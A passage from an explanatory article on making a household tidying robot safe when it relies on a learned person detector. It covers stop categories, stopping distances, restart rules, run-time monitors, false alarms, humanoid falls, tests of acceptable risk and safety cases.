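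The tests must include blankets with nobody under them. Otherwise, a detector that reports a person under every blanket would pass, and the robot would never pick up a blanket. The manufacturer also needs to limit false alarms, perhaps to one needless stop in 20 blankets.

If the detector fails the test, the results can still be useful. Suppose it misses four children, all in rooms darker than 30 lux. The manufacturer could prevent the robot from handling blankets below 50 lux, which a simple light sensor can measure, and then test the restricted robot in homes the manufacturer has not used before.

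## Making the robot stop safely

Even when the detector correctly reports the child under the blanket, the robot must still stop before it reaches the child. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), the current edition of ISO 13482, has clauses on stopping, speed control, and start-up and restart. The 2024 draft adds separate clauses on start and restart interlocks and on moving a robot in an emergency. Both editions rely on other standards for much of the detail: IEC 60204-1 for what happens to the power, ISO 13850 for emergency stops, and ISO 13855 for safe distances.

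### Three categories of stop

IEC 60204-1 covers the electrical equipment of machines and defines three categories of stop:

| Category | What happens | Effect on the tidying robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The controller cuts power to the motors at once | Brakes clamp the wheels and the arm wherever they are |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to rest under control, then lose power | The robot slows down along its planned path, then the brakes lock |
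| 2 | The motors bring the machine to rest and keep their power | The robot stands still while its motors hold the arm up |

A category 0 stop depends on the fewest working parts but is also the roughest. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, a robot arm can leave its programmed path during the stop because each joint brakes as fast as it can. An arm that was due to pass 10 cm above a child's head might come closer. Universal Robots, which makes arms for factories, uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety controls have a fault.

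Suppliers disagree about category 2. *Stop Category*, a page by the sensor maker wenglor, allows it only for changing the operating mode and rules it out in case of danger. Schneider Electric lists it alongside categories 0 and 1 and bases the choice on the risk assessment and on what the machine has to do. The stricter rule is right for emergency stops, since ISO 13850 permits only categories 0 and 1 for them. It seems too strict for protective stops, because a robot carrying a pan may need power to keep the pan level. With the power on, the motors could move the robot at any moment, so the manufacturer needs a second safety function to check that it stays still.

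ABB's *Product manual* for a factory robot controller describes the usual way to trigger a protective stop. Devices that sense a person's presence connect to dedicated safety inputs, and a signal at one of these inputs causes a category 0 or category 1 stop. In the tidying robot, the learned detector replaces those devices.

### From the camera to a standstill

Suppose a child crawls out from behind the sofa while the tidying robot is driving at 0.6 m/s. The times below are illustrative.

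| Step | Time | Distance the robot travels |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next image | up to 0.10 s | 6 cm |
| Collect light and transfer the image | 0.05 s | 3 cm |
| Run the detector | 0.10 s | 6 cm |
| Track the detection and decide to stop | 0.03 s | 1.8 cm |
| Switch the motors from driving to braking | 0.02 s | 1.2 cm |
| Brake at 1 m/s² | 0.60 s | 18 cm |
| Total | 0.90 s | 36 cm |

The robot covers half its stopping distance before it begins to slow down. It travels another 19.2 cm after the stop command, just within the 20 cm allowed in the test plan for the child under the blanket. This margin is too small, because on a polished floor where the robot can decelerate at only 0.8 m/s², braking alone takes 22.5 cm. The draft of ISO 13482 has a short annex with an example of how to evaluate braking distance, and the companion report on test methods, ISO/TR 23482-1, includes braking on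 slopes and operation in slippery environments.

The manufacturer can monitor almost every step in the table. If the camera freezes, the time stamps on its images stop advancing. If the detector's computer crashes, its messages stop arriving, and the safety controller can respond by stopping the robot. A broken wire to the brakes can also stop the robot if the brakes need current to stay released.

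None of these checks helps when the detector labels the child "blanket". The safety controller then receives a valid message ten times a second that nobody is in the way, so it does not start a protective stop, and the robot's log shows normal operation. The miss disables the stop as completely as a cut wire would, but without signalling a fault.

An IEEE study group on humanoid robots came to a similar view of the standards. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports that existing requirements for identifying people near collaborative robots are far from setting a target success rate.

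### The emergency stop

An emergency stop depends on a person instead of the detector. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* calls it a "complementary protective measure", a backup that designers do not count as a primary means of reducing risk. The control has to be available wherever someone might need it.

That condition is hard to meet in a home. Suppose a parent is sitting 4 m away when the robot heads for the child. The parent needs a second to notice, another to get up and 2.5 seconds to cross the room at 1.6 m/s. In those 4.5 seconds the robot covers 2.7 m. With a remote control in hand, the parent might react in 1.5 seconds, and the robot would cover 0.9 m before it began to brake. But remote controls get lost, and wireless ones lose their connection. ISO/TR 23482-1 has a separate test for lost connections.

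If a parent is slow to reach the stop button, a two-year-old can't be expected to press it instead. The child doesn't know what the button does, may be too short to reach it, and may have a hand trapped under the robot. A voice command would be a useful addition because a parent could shout "stop" from the next room. It would be a poor replacement for the button, though, because a second learned model would have to recognise the word over a crying child and a television.

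### How far away the robot must react

The robot needs 36 cm to stop for a child who is lying still. If a person is walking towards it, the person also covers ground before the robot comes to rest:

distance needed = robot's travel + person's speed × time to standstill

At a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, this distance is 0.36 + 1.6 × 0.9 = 1.80 m. After the nine-frame calculation, a manufacturer might have the software wait for up to nine more images before it decides. The robot and the person would then approach each other at 2.2 m/s for another 0.9 seconds, which adds 2.2 × 0.9 = 1.98 m. The total is 3.78 m, the width of many living rooms.

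| Robot's speed | Person lying still | Person walking towards the robot | The same, after nine more images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m/s | 0.36 m | 1.80 m | 3.78 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.11 m | 0.99 m | 2.65 m |
| 0.1 m/s | 0.04 m | 0.68 m | 2.21 m |

The robot can wait for more images when the child lies still, since waiting raises the distance at full speed only from 0.36 m to 0.90 m. However, successive images in these encounters are nearly identical, so extra ones add little. When a child is running, the images differ more and another one would be more useful, but the robot has no time to wait for it.

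Like ISO 13855, the formula multiplies the speed of approach by the total stopping time, but it leaves out several additions. The standard adds an allowance for how far a hand or body can get past a sensor before it responds. The manufacturer also has to allow for errors in the measured positions and for the robot's reach. An arm that sticks out 50 cm and a position error of 10 cm would raise the distance from 1.80 m to 2.40 m. The formula uses an adult's walking pace of 1.6 m/s. For a child running at 2.5 m/s, the distance is 2.61 m even without those additions.

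Prather and Keller refer to the 2024 edition of ISO 13855, which covers moving as well as fixed hazards. The study group explains that the calculation for a mobile robot has to combine the relative speed of the robot and the person, the distance between them and the time the robot needs to reach a safe state. The draft of ISO 13482 cites the 2010 edition by year, so only that edition applies unless ISO changes the reference in the final text.

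ISO 4448-1, a technical report on robots that share pavements with pedestrians, uses a simpler rule. It introduces a "shy distance", the minimum distance that a robot should try to keep from bystanders. According to Prather and Keller, existing standards for mobile robots don't set such a distance and leave it to be calculated.

Neither approach suits a robot that works among people. A circle with a radius of 1.80 m around one person in the middle of a 20 m² living room covers half the floor. Melonee Wise, a robotics executive, says in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* that mobile robots in warehouses stay safe by keeping their distance and stopping when someone gets too close, but a humanoid is there to touch things. The tidying robot is too, so slowing to 0.1 m/s inside the circle makes more sense. At that speed, a bump from its padded front does little harm.

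### Starting again

A robot that has stopped needs a rule for when it may move again. A restart interlock is meant to keep a machine from moving again just because the signal that stopped it has gone. In a factory, someone typically looks to check that the danger zone is empty, then presses a reset button outside it.

When a learned detector stops detecting a person, that is only weak evidence that the person has left. Suppose a robot stops because it detects a child's foot beside a blanket. The child pulls the foot under the blanket, and the detector now detects only the blanket. If the robot resumes automatically after two seconds, it drives on even though the child is still there and is now harder to detect. Flickering detections cause the same accident more slowly, because a robot that stops for each detection and resumes in between can advance 20 or 30 cm each time until it touches the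 child.

Asking a parent to confirm every restart would prevent both only if the parent walks over and looks. After repeated stops for a coat on a chair, many parents will tap "resume" from the kitchen. After an ordinary stop, it is better to let the robot back away by itself, treat the spot as occupied for ten minutes and tidy somewhere else. It could still back into someone, so it must reverse slowly and have a rear bumper. The manufacturer can then require a person's confirmation only for the few stops that follow contact, when someone should come and look anyway.

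### Monitors for an unreliable detector

A detector gives no warning when it misses something, so some developers add a run-time monitor. This separate program checks the detector's output while the robot works and stops or slows the robot when the output looks unreliable.

The simplest monitors use confidence scores. A detector usually gives each label a score, such as 0.70 for "blanket" and 0.25 for "person". The manufacturer could make the robot stop whenever the score for "person" exceeds 0.1, even if another label scores higher. This catches cases in which the model is uncertain between two labels. But the robot would not stop if a child were under a blanket and the model gave "blanket" a score of 0.97, and trained models often give high scores to wrong answers.

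Out-of-distribution detection compares a new image, or the network's internal response to it, with the training data and flags anything unfamiliar. It might flag a lens smeared with jam or the family's first Christmas tree. The half-covered child is a harder case because most of the image is an ordinary blanket, and the training data contain thousands of blankets. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) points out that confidence and out-of-distribution checks both depend on the model and dataset used, and give no firm guarantee that the system meets a safety requirement.

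Disagreement between sensors is more promising, because a second sensor can add information that the camera image lacks. If the detector reports a blanket lying flat and a depth sensor measures a heap 20 cm high, the robot has a reason to slow down. It will also slow down for cushions under a blanket, which produce the same heap. If a thick quilt causes every sensor to make the same error, comparing them will not reveal it.

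Yang and Wang built a fourth kind of monitor, called FAME, which checks the detector's output against a written rule. They tested it in a driving simulator with a widely used detection network. The rule required the network to detect any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 m ahead, with a confidence above 0.8, in at least 90% of images. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians. The network broke the rule in 31 of the difficult runs without any sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. It needed less than 0.1% of the network's computing time, so a household robot could run something similar.

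In one run, a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian, and the network's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three images. In another, the car turned into low sun and the network failed to detect a nearby pedestrian for 12 images in a row. The monitor detected that a pedestrian it had been tracking had vanished without leaving the area. In both runs, the network had detected the pedestrian before these failures.

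The two failures that the monitor missed are more like the case of the child under the blanket, because the network confidently labelled each pedestrian as some other object, such as a statue. Yang and Wang attribute this to a gap in the rule, not to the monitor, and propose a further rule that the network must never label a real pedestrian "statue". Developers can apply that rule in a simulator, which has a record of what every object is. A robot in a living room has only its sensors, and it would not need the rule if they could detect the child under the blanket.

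The 93.5% also comes from only 31 failures, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 99%, and it depends on which kinds of failure occur. Suppose the tidying robot's detector misses one half-covered child in 50. A monitor that caught 93.5% of these misses would reduce them to about one in 775. But if the detector confidently labels most of the missed children "blanket", which is likely, the monitor might catch hardly any, and the rate would stay near one in 50. A manufacturer therefore has to measure the monitor on the detector's own misses, cell by cell, and can't reuse a percentage measured on another system.

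The robot's response to a warning is a separate choice. Yang and Wang write that the system can stop, switch to a simpler backup, or carry on more cautiously. If the warning is about a blanket, the tidying robot could carry on at 0.1 m/s or leave the blanket where it is, and neither would inconvenience the family much.

### Needless stops

FAME raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary scenarios. Yang and Wang calculate that this result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. If the tidying robot approaches 60 objects a day, a 3.6% rate would mean about 15 needless stops in its 420 weekly approaches. If a child is under one of the blankets once a week and the robot stops for that too, about 15 of its 16 weekly stops are false alarms. Parents who have learned this will probably restart the robot without looking, even when a child is there.

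Yang and Wang call such stops nuisance activations and warn that they create new risks and undermine trust, giving the example of sudden braking on a clear road. In a home, the larger danger may be how owners respond. They can switch off person detection in the app, tape over a sensor that keeps reacting to the radiator, or run the robot at night, when the rooms are dark and nobody is watching it. A monitor that works well in the laboratory can make homes less safe if a tenth of families disable it.

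The manufacturer can make disabling person detection less attractive. If the robot slows down instead of stopping, most false alarms delay it by only a few seconds and nobody has to get up. The software can also allow full speed only while person detection is working, so a family that switches it off gets a robot that moves slowly everywhere. Some families will put up with a slow robot, which is fine.

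Field data would show whether this works. With the family's consent, a manufacturer can record how often owners resume within two seconds of a stop and use this to estimate how many of them look first. The estimate also belongs in the hazard analysis, which would otherwise rely on a guess about how closely parents supervise the robot.

### When standing still does harm

So far a stop has counted as the safe outcome, at worst a nuisance. For a robot with an arm, this is often wrong.

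If the arm is pressing a child against the sofa with 50 N when the controller cuts the power, the brakes lock and the arm keeps pressing. A parent has to bend a locked joint or drag the whole machine away. The manufacturer can fit a brake release or build joints that give way when someone pushes them, but an arm with such joints may also sink under its own weight. A similar problem occurs when a robot stops with a wheel on a child's hand, because the weight stays on the fingers until someone lifts the robot. The mower standard requires the machine to back away after a collision. This is sensible when a bumper hits someone, but it may be wrong when a wheel is on a hand, because the wheel would roll over the fingers again.

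A robot carrying a hot drink may spill it by braking hard. Braking at 1 m/s² tilts the surface of the liquid by about 6 degrees, so in a mug 8 cm wide it rises 4 mm at the edge. Braking at 5 m/s² would shorten the braking distance from 18 cm to less than 4 cm, but the liquid would rise 2 cm and probably spill. Sloshing would raise it further in both cases. The manufacturer has to weigh the risk of stopping too late for the child's hand against the risk of spilling tea on the child, or else forbid the robot to carry open hot drinks. The robot also shouldn't drop a heavy object, such as a vase, when it loses power. Prather and Keller cite an ISO technical report that recommends that grippers keep hold of their load if the power fails.

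A robot can also stop in a doorway. Pushing a 30 kg robot with locked wheels across a wooden floor may take around 150 N, which is too much for many elderly people and a serious obstacle if the kitchen is on fire. The draft's clause on moving a robot in an emergency addresses this kind of problem. A lever that frees the wheels would reduce the force needed to a small fraction of that, as long as people know where the lever is.

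For the tidying robot, these cases lead to different responses to different events. The following is one possible design.

| Event | Response | Before normal work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reports a person in the path | Controlled stop with power on, then the robot backs away slowly | The spot counts as occupied for ten minutes |
| Monitor finds the detector's output doubtful | The robot slows to 0.1 m/s or leaves the object alone | The output has been normal for several seconds |
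| Bumper or gripper touches something unexpected | The wheels stop, and the arm stops pressing | A person comes and looks |
| The safety electronics have a fault | Category 0, with brakes that someone can release by hand | The robot passes a self-test or goes for repair |
| Someone presses the emergency stop | Category 1 | The person releases the button and then presses start |

### Robots that fall when they lose power

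A category 0 stop can make a two-legged robot fall. *Beyond the Collision*, a trade-press article in Machine Design, warns that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever led to the stop. Prather and Keller put the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg. If its centre of mass drops 80 cm, the fall releases about 500 J, nearly a hundred times the kinetic energy of the tidying robot at full speed. Locking the joints doesn't solve the problem. The study group advises designers to assume that a locked pose is unstable.

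Most safety standards require that a stop introduce no new hazards. A walking humanoid can hardly meet this requirement as written, because it may need to take another step or swing its arms to reach a stable stance, and it could step on someone's foot or hit someone with an arm. Prather and Keller conclude that designers can reduce the risk of falling but can't eliminate it, and that standards will have to define how the robot should behave when a fall is unavoidable.

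The study group gives one solution, stressing that it is an example and not a proposed requirement. The robot keeps a zone around itself with a radius equal to its height, stretched in the direction it is moving. If a person enters the zone, the robot puts both feet on the ground and stands practically still, posed so that it would fall away from the person if the power failed.

A robot 1.63 m tall can fall on anyone within about 1.6 m. If it needs one second to reach that stance, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers another 1.6 m in that time, so the robot has to detect them from at least 3.2 m away. In a living room, it would have to stand still almost all the time. The plan also relies on the detector twice, first to notice that someone is near and then to choose the direction of the fall. If the robot detects a parent on its left but misses a child on its right, it will fall toward the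 child.

Agility Robotics is an American maker of humanoids for warehouses and factories. According to its *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of its robot Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell whenever it lost contact with the controller. Agility later moved the controller on board and added a category 1 stop, so that Digit comes to rest under control before the power goes off, or when communication fails. All the humanoids Agility has deployed still work behind physical barriers.

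Agility wants its fifth-generation robot to work near people without barriers, keeping a safe distance by using human detection that runs on the robot's own computer. The company plans to measure how well its AI performs, including how well it detects AI failures, and to keep monitoring the models after deployment. It gives no miss rate or performance level for human detection. It expects homes to come much later than factories and to require far more evidence.

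Synapticon's *Safety for Humanoid Robots*, a white paper from a maker of motion-control components, proposes replacing the simple safe stop with active stabilisation and limits on movement, even when the power fails. The robot would need stored energy for its last few seconds of operation. Its balance software would become part of the safety system, and proving that software safe would be demanding. In 2025, Prather and Keller found no standard test methods for showing that balance works as a safety function, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, still a committee draft, covers only industrial settings. The study group suggests measuring how often a robot recovers after someone deliberately unbalances it, how hard it hits the ground, and what pose it ends up in.

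It also lists physical measures that could soften a fall, including padded contact points, a low centre of gravity and airbags. A maker of household humanoids could go further and put the robot on a wide wheeled base. The robot couldn't climb stairs, but it would stay upright without power.

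## Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

Padding, speed limits, scanners and a well-tested detector still leave some risk, because the detector will eventually miss someone. Before selling the tidying robot, the manufacturer has to decide whether this residual risk is low enough, tell users about it, and record its reasoning so that others can check it.

### What ISO 12100 and ISO 13482 require

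In ISO 12100, this decision is part of risk evaluation. ISO's October 2025 draft of the next edition defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", with the law as a minimum. According to a note, this is usually the level at which further feasible measures or spending would not reduce the risk significantly. After working through safe design, safeguards and information for use, a designer has reduced the risk adequately if:

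- the designer has considered all operating conditions and all the ways in which people intervene in the machine's work
- the hazards are gone or the risks are at a tolerable level
- the designer has dealt with any new hazards that the measures introduced
- users know enough about the residual risks
- the measures are compatible with one another
- the designer has considered what could happen if amateurs use a machine meant for professionals
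- the measures don't make the machine harder to use or worsen the operator's working conditions.

A designer can work through this list for a relay or a guard, but the first two conditions are hard to apply to misses. Nobody can consider every blanket, pose and lamp in every home, and the second condition depends on the definition of tolerable risk, which contains no number.

ISO similarly describes the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 as reducing risks "to an acceptable level", and the scope of the 2024 draft repeats the phrase. The draft defines a hazardous speed as one that creates an unacceptable risk (ISO, 2024), so a manufacturer has to decide what risk is acceptable before it can determine which speeds are hazardous. The draft's mandatory annex on safety functions leads to a performance level, but engineers disagree about whether a performance level covers misses at all. ISO could still set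 a tolerable miss rate in the second edition, which it lists as a final draft awaiting approval. In the meantime, the manufacturer has to choose a tolerable miss rate and justify it.

### What a warning can do in a home

ISO requires manufacturers to identify residual risks in the information for use, which includes manuals, labels and warning signals. The ISO 13482 draft has a main clause on information for use, with separate parts for markings, the user manual and the service manual. Most of its clauses on individual hazards, including the one on autonomous decisions, also have a part on information for use. BSI tells manufacturers to make sure users understand how to operate the robot safely.

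An honest warning for the tidying robot might read: "The robot may not recognise a child who is partly under a blanket. Keep children out of rooms where it is working." A parent who reads this can act on it, at least for the first few weeks. A two-year-old can't read it, and a babysitter who comes for one evening has probably never seen the manual. In a small flat with young children, a family that followed the warning could hardly use the robot.

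ISO distinguishes the residual risk after the designer's measures from the risk that remains after the user has added more. In a home, that user may be a tired parent. ISO does not allow warnings and instructions to replace safe design or safeguards, and notes from experience that people may not follow them. Forbidding use near children doesn't remove them from the hazard analysis either, because ISO requires designers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a parent letting the robot tidy while a toddler plays.

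A manufacturer also can't warn people about a triggering condition that it hasn't discovered. Instructions are more useful for things an adult can do or check, such as finding the lever that frees the wheels or looking under the blanket before pressing "resume".

### Four tests of acceptability

British safety law requires many risks to be kept as low as reasonably practicable. This means a measure is necessary unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. ISO's note on tolerable risk is close to this test, but it mentions feasibility and significant reductions instead of gross disproportion.

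Suppose a heat camera adds €40 to the cost of each of 10,000 robots, or €400,000 in total, and would prevent six of the eight serious injuries the manufacturer expects over the robots' lifetime. That is about €67,000 per injury prevented, so the manufacturer should clearly fit the camera. But if the detector's miss rate is a hundredth of what the manufacturer thinks, the camera costs about €6.7 million per injury prevented. The decision therefore depends on the miss rate, which is the hardest number to establish.

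The advantage of this test is that a manufacturer can't stop at a target if an easy improvement is still available. Creeping near objects delays a family by about four minutes a day, so leaving it out would be hard to justify. The weakness is that the test sets no upper limit on risk. A robot that carries hot oil past a toddler could be as safe as anyone can reasonably make it and still be too dangerous. The manufacturer also pays for the safety measures while the family suffers the injuries, so its cost estimates deserve careful checking.

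Another test is whether the robot is at least as safe as an existing product. The ISO 12100 draft allows such comparisons, including comparisons of parts of machines, if the existing machine meets its own type-C standard and the two have comparable designs, uses, hazards, specifications and conditions of use. Even then, the designer has to do a risk assessment. In ISO's example, a designer comparing a band saw for meat with one for wood has to assess the different materials separately.

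The tidying robot is only partly comparable to a robot vacuum cleaner. A 4 kg vacuum cleaner moving at 0.3 m/s has 0.18 J of kinetic energy, and the 30 kg tidying robot has 0.15 J when it creeps at 0.1 m/s. A bump from either has similar energy, but the tidying robot puts more load under each wheel and also has an arm. Comparison with an existing product is easy to explain to buyers and works best for a new version of a robot that has been on sale for years. The first tidying robot on the market has no predecessor, and if the second only has to match it, any weakness in the first becomes the norm.

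Families would probably ask instead whether the robot is as safe as a careful person doing the same job. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly compares self-driving cars with careful and competent human drivers. In a home, this comparison is useful because it covers whether the robot identifies objects correctly and also how hard it pushes. Putting a heart tablet in a toy box breaks no force limit, but a careful adult wouldn't do it.

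However, nobody records how often adults step on children under blankets, whereas police forces and insurers record car crashes. If it happens once in a million encounters with a blanket, showing that the robot is no worse would take about three million encounters without a miss. Few parents would accept a robot that fails every time a child lies under a certain striped blanket, even if it does better than an adult on average because it never gets tired or distracted.

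A fixed numerical limit is the easiest criterion to check, and every manufacturer can use the same one. The upper limit of performance level b is 10⁻⁵ dangerous events an hour. At that rate, a robot that works two hours a day would average 0.0073 dangerous events a year. A family might consider that acceptable, but a manufacturer with 10,000 of these robots in use should expect 73 a year.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a one-in-a-million annual risk of death as very low. A robot at the upper limit of level b would meet that guideline only if fewer than one dangerous event in 7,300 were fatal. This is plausible for a padded robot that bumps into people, but much less so for one that carries hot oil. A limit on deaths also doesn't restrict non-fatal injuries, such as crushed fingers.

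A manufacturer can combine these tests. A numerical limit sets the maximum risk, the test of reasonable practicability requires cheap improvements even when the risk is below that limit, and comparison with a careful person is a useful check on individual scenes. A low average risk is a weak defence if the robot would repeatedly do something that any attentive adult would avoid. Comparison with existing products is the least useful test, at least until such robots have a safety record.

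### Building the case for a learned detector

A safety case sets out these decisions as an argument. The manufacturer states a top claim, divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one, and lists the assumptions. Engineers often draw the result as a tree. A reader who disagrees can then point to the claim or assumption that seems wrong.

Nolte and colleagues explain in Bayesian terms why a learned detector makes the argument harder. Rigorous engineering normally gives good reason to expect that a system is safe before anyone tests it, and the tests then confirm or refute that expectation. Learned models and environments that nobody can fully describe both weaken the initial expectation, so the tests have to provide more of the evidence.

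*Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, presents a six-stage method for arguing that a learned component is safe. In each stage, the manufacturer produces evidence and fills in a safety case pattern, which is a template for part of the argument. The right-hand column shows how the stages apply to the tidying robot.

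| Stage | What the manufacturer does | Evidence for the tidying robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which of the robot's safety requirements the learned model has to meet | A hazard analysis showing that the detector must report hands and feet on the floor |
| 2. Requirements | Turns these into requirements for the model's performance and its robustness to changing conditions | Fewer than one miss in 1,000 half-covered children, in light down to 20 lux |
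| 3. Data | States what the data must contain and shows that they do | The number of recordings in each test cell, checks of the labels, and a list of empty cells |
| 4. Learning | Trains the model and records the design choices | A training log and a comparison of candidate models |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model on data that its developers have not used | Recordings from homes that the developers have never seen |
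| 6. Deployment | Builds the model into the robot and tests the two together | Runs of the complete robot towards a dummy |

AMLAS is practical because it prevents a manufacturer from presenting a high test score without explaining where the requirement or the data came from. It doesn't supply the number in stage 2, and its argument covers only the learned component. York's guidance for the whole system, called SACE, has eight stages and sits above AMLAS, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*. For the tidying robot, the whole-system argument would include the scanner, the brakes and the family.

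UL 4600 is a standard for the safety case of a product that works without human supervision. UL wrote it mainly for self-driving cars, but also names mining, farming and maintenance machines and light drones, and expects later product standards to adapt it to other uses. The manufacturer has to address a list of topics, including risk analysis, testing, data integrity, software tools, interaction with people other than drivers, and the product's whole life cycle. UL does not set pass/fail criteria for safety or an acceptable level of risk. In principle, one manufacturer could argue for a limit of one miss in 1,000 half-covered children and another for one in 100, and both could address every topic. The list is still useful, because a manufacturer who had forgotten about visitors would have to think about them.

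ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles and is more specific about how to develop a model. Kurzidem and colleagues, who used it for their industrial person detector, describe a cycle of setting requirements, specifying and collecting data, choosing an algorithm, measuring its performance and reducing its weaknesses. Developers repeat the cycle until they have enough evidence for a safety argument, then judge how much confidence the argument deserves. The evidence includes test results and properties such as robustness, which developers often have to justify in words because test data are limited. They keep monitoring the system after release.

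Developers need safety requirements for the whole vehicle before they start this cycle. Nolte and colleagues criticise the specification for demanding that developers link those requirements to the model without explaining how. Kurzidem and colleagues think developers cannot derive definite requirements for the model's performance at the outset, and prefer to refine them as they learn more. This is realistic in a research project, but a manufacturer that follows their advice should fix the miss limit before the final test. Otherwise, it could choose a limit that its detector happens to meet.

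ISO's application guide to ISO 13482 contains worked risk assessments for robots that fetch and carry things at home. A manufacturer can use them as a starting point for identifying hazards and choosing protective measures, but they are not safety cases for a learned detector. In a closer technical example from a factory setting, *Monitoring RAS operation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues use an overhead camera and a neural network to keep a worker and a robot arm apart. They trained the network on about 24,000 images, half of them simulated, and they enlarge the area around each detected person or robot to allow for camera calibration errors. They warn that the method is not yet certified for industrial use and that nobody should rely on it as the only safety system.

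### A short safety case for the tidying robot

In this example, the manufacturer has lowered the robot's top speed to 0.4 m/s and fitted a padded skirt that pushes hands aside before a wheel reaches them. The robot slows to 0.1 m/s near anything its scanner detects. The detector has to stop the robot for hands and feet below the scanner's beam.

The top claim is that the robot is acceptably safe for people in ordinary homes. It covers only contact with the robot's moving base. "Acceptably safe" means that there are fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous misses an hour and that the manufacturer has taken every reasonably practicable safety measure. The manufacturer limits hardware failures separately. A complete safety case would also need branches for the arm and the objects it carries.

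| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions: the stated conditions match the homes where the robot will work | A survey of 1,200 trial homes, and a light sensor that keeps the robot docked below 20 lux | Customers' homes resemble the trial homes, and half-covered children make up 1% of encounters |
| Contact energy: if the base touches someone, the injury is slight | Force measurements with the detector disconnected (about 10 N at 0.1 m/s and 160 N at 0.4 m/s), and tests of the skirt with artificial hands | Force limits for adults are a usable guide for children, and the skirt stays intact |
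| Detection: the detector misses fewer than one person in 50,000 encounters | 3,600 recordings of half-covered children and 300,000 independent ordinary encounters, all without a miss | Recordings from the same home are only weakly correlated, and the robot on sale uses exactly the model tested |
| Stopping: once the detector reports a person, the robot stops in time | A measured distance of 20 cm from image to standstill, and 300 runs towards a dummy without contact | Floors provide enough grip for braking |

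### Which claim gives way first

The stopping claim is the hardest to refute. On a polished floor where the robot can decelerate at only 0.8 m/s², its stopping distance grows from 20 cm to 22 cm. A sceptic can test this in an afternoon, and the manufacturer can compensate by making the robot brake slightly earlier.

The contact claim is weaker. ISO/TS 15066 gives no force limits for children, so "slight" is partly a guess. The skirt may also catch on rugs, and if the manufacturer raises it to prevent that, a small finger may fit underneath. However, engineers can find these problems with measuring devices and artificial hands, without relying on the detector.

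The detection claim fails first, even if every test result is correct. If half-covered children make up 1% of encounters, the test results allow them to contribute up to 1 × 10⁻⁵ to the miss probability, half the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁵. But in winter, with more blankets on the floor, half-covered children might make up 5% of encounters. With the same detector and test results, their contribution could then be up to 5 × 10⁻⁵, two and a half times the whole limit.

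The limit can also be challenged, because level b is based on the assumption that exposure is rare. If a toddler plays on the floor every day, the required level rises to c, and the permitted miss probability falls to 6 × 10⁻⁶. Even if half-covered children make up 1% of encounters, the recordings can't show that the miss probability is that low.

The conclusion is just as sensitive to the assumed correlation between recordings from the same home. With three recordings per home and a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the 3,600 recordings are equivalent to 1,800 independent ones instead of 3,000. The lowest miss rate they can then support is one in 600, which is above the limit of one in 1,000.

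Finally, the evidence applies only to the model the manufacturer tested. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, point out that fine-tuning a model changes its behaviour and makes earlier proofs and validation obsolete. Even retraining the detector to stop false alarms caused by coats on chairs would therefore weaken the claim.

More recordings would help with some of these attacks, but changing the design may be cheaper. The robot could move at 0.1 m/s everywhere whenever a parent has indicated in the app that a child is at home. Crossing a 5 m room would take 50 seconds instead of about 13, and a bump would exert about 10 N even if the detector missed the child. The argument would then rest mostly on the contact claim. The manufacturer would still have to prove that the skirt works. Parents would also have to keep the setting up to date,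 so it would be safer for the robot to assume by default that a child is at home.

### Looking for evidence that the robot is safe

A common objection to safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias, because the people who write them start from the conclusion that the product is safe and look for evidence to support it. Nancy Leveson has argued this for years, and prefers analyses such as STPA that try to show how a system could be unsafe.

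A British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had weakened the work on its safety case.

To ensure safety, Wang and colleagues' factory system discards any classification with a confidence below, for example, 80%. This reduces false alarms, but it also discards a detection of a worker if the network is only 70% confident. Wang and colleagues note that processing a stream of images can make up for an object missed in one of them. That helps with a brief error, but not with a worker whose pose keeps the confidence at 70% for ten seconds. To judge whether the threshold makes the system safer, a reader would need to know how many people were among the discarded results.

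Defenders of safety cases reply that the format doesn't prevent anyone from looking for counter-evidence. The manufacturer can pay a separate team to look for flaws in the argument, include that team's objections in the document, and state before each test which result would make it withdraw a claim. Scenarios from STPA can serve as objections, and an independent assessor can also challenge the case. These measures work well against a biased argument but less well against biased data. A sceptical reader who receives recordings only from tidy homes may suspect a problem, but can't calculate the miss rate in untidy ones.

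### Conditions that nobody has thought of

The other main objection is that no argument can cover triggering conditions that nobody knows about. Nolte and colleagues agree that developers can reduce the uncertainty of an open world but never eliminate it. Even if a safety case lists every known condition, the next accident may involve an object nobody considered, such as an inflatable paddling pool.

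Random testing partly addresses this problem. If the test encounters are a fair sample of real ones, a test with no misses puts a statistical upper bound on the total miss rate, including misses from causes nobody has imagined. However, the test may not include rare conditions. Suppose the detector always misses something that appears in one of every 100,000 encounters. There is a 22% chance that it never appears in 150,000 test encounters. Once 10,000 robots are in use and have a combined 10,000 encounters a day, it will appear about once every ten days.

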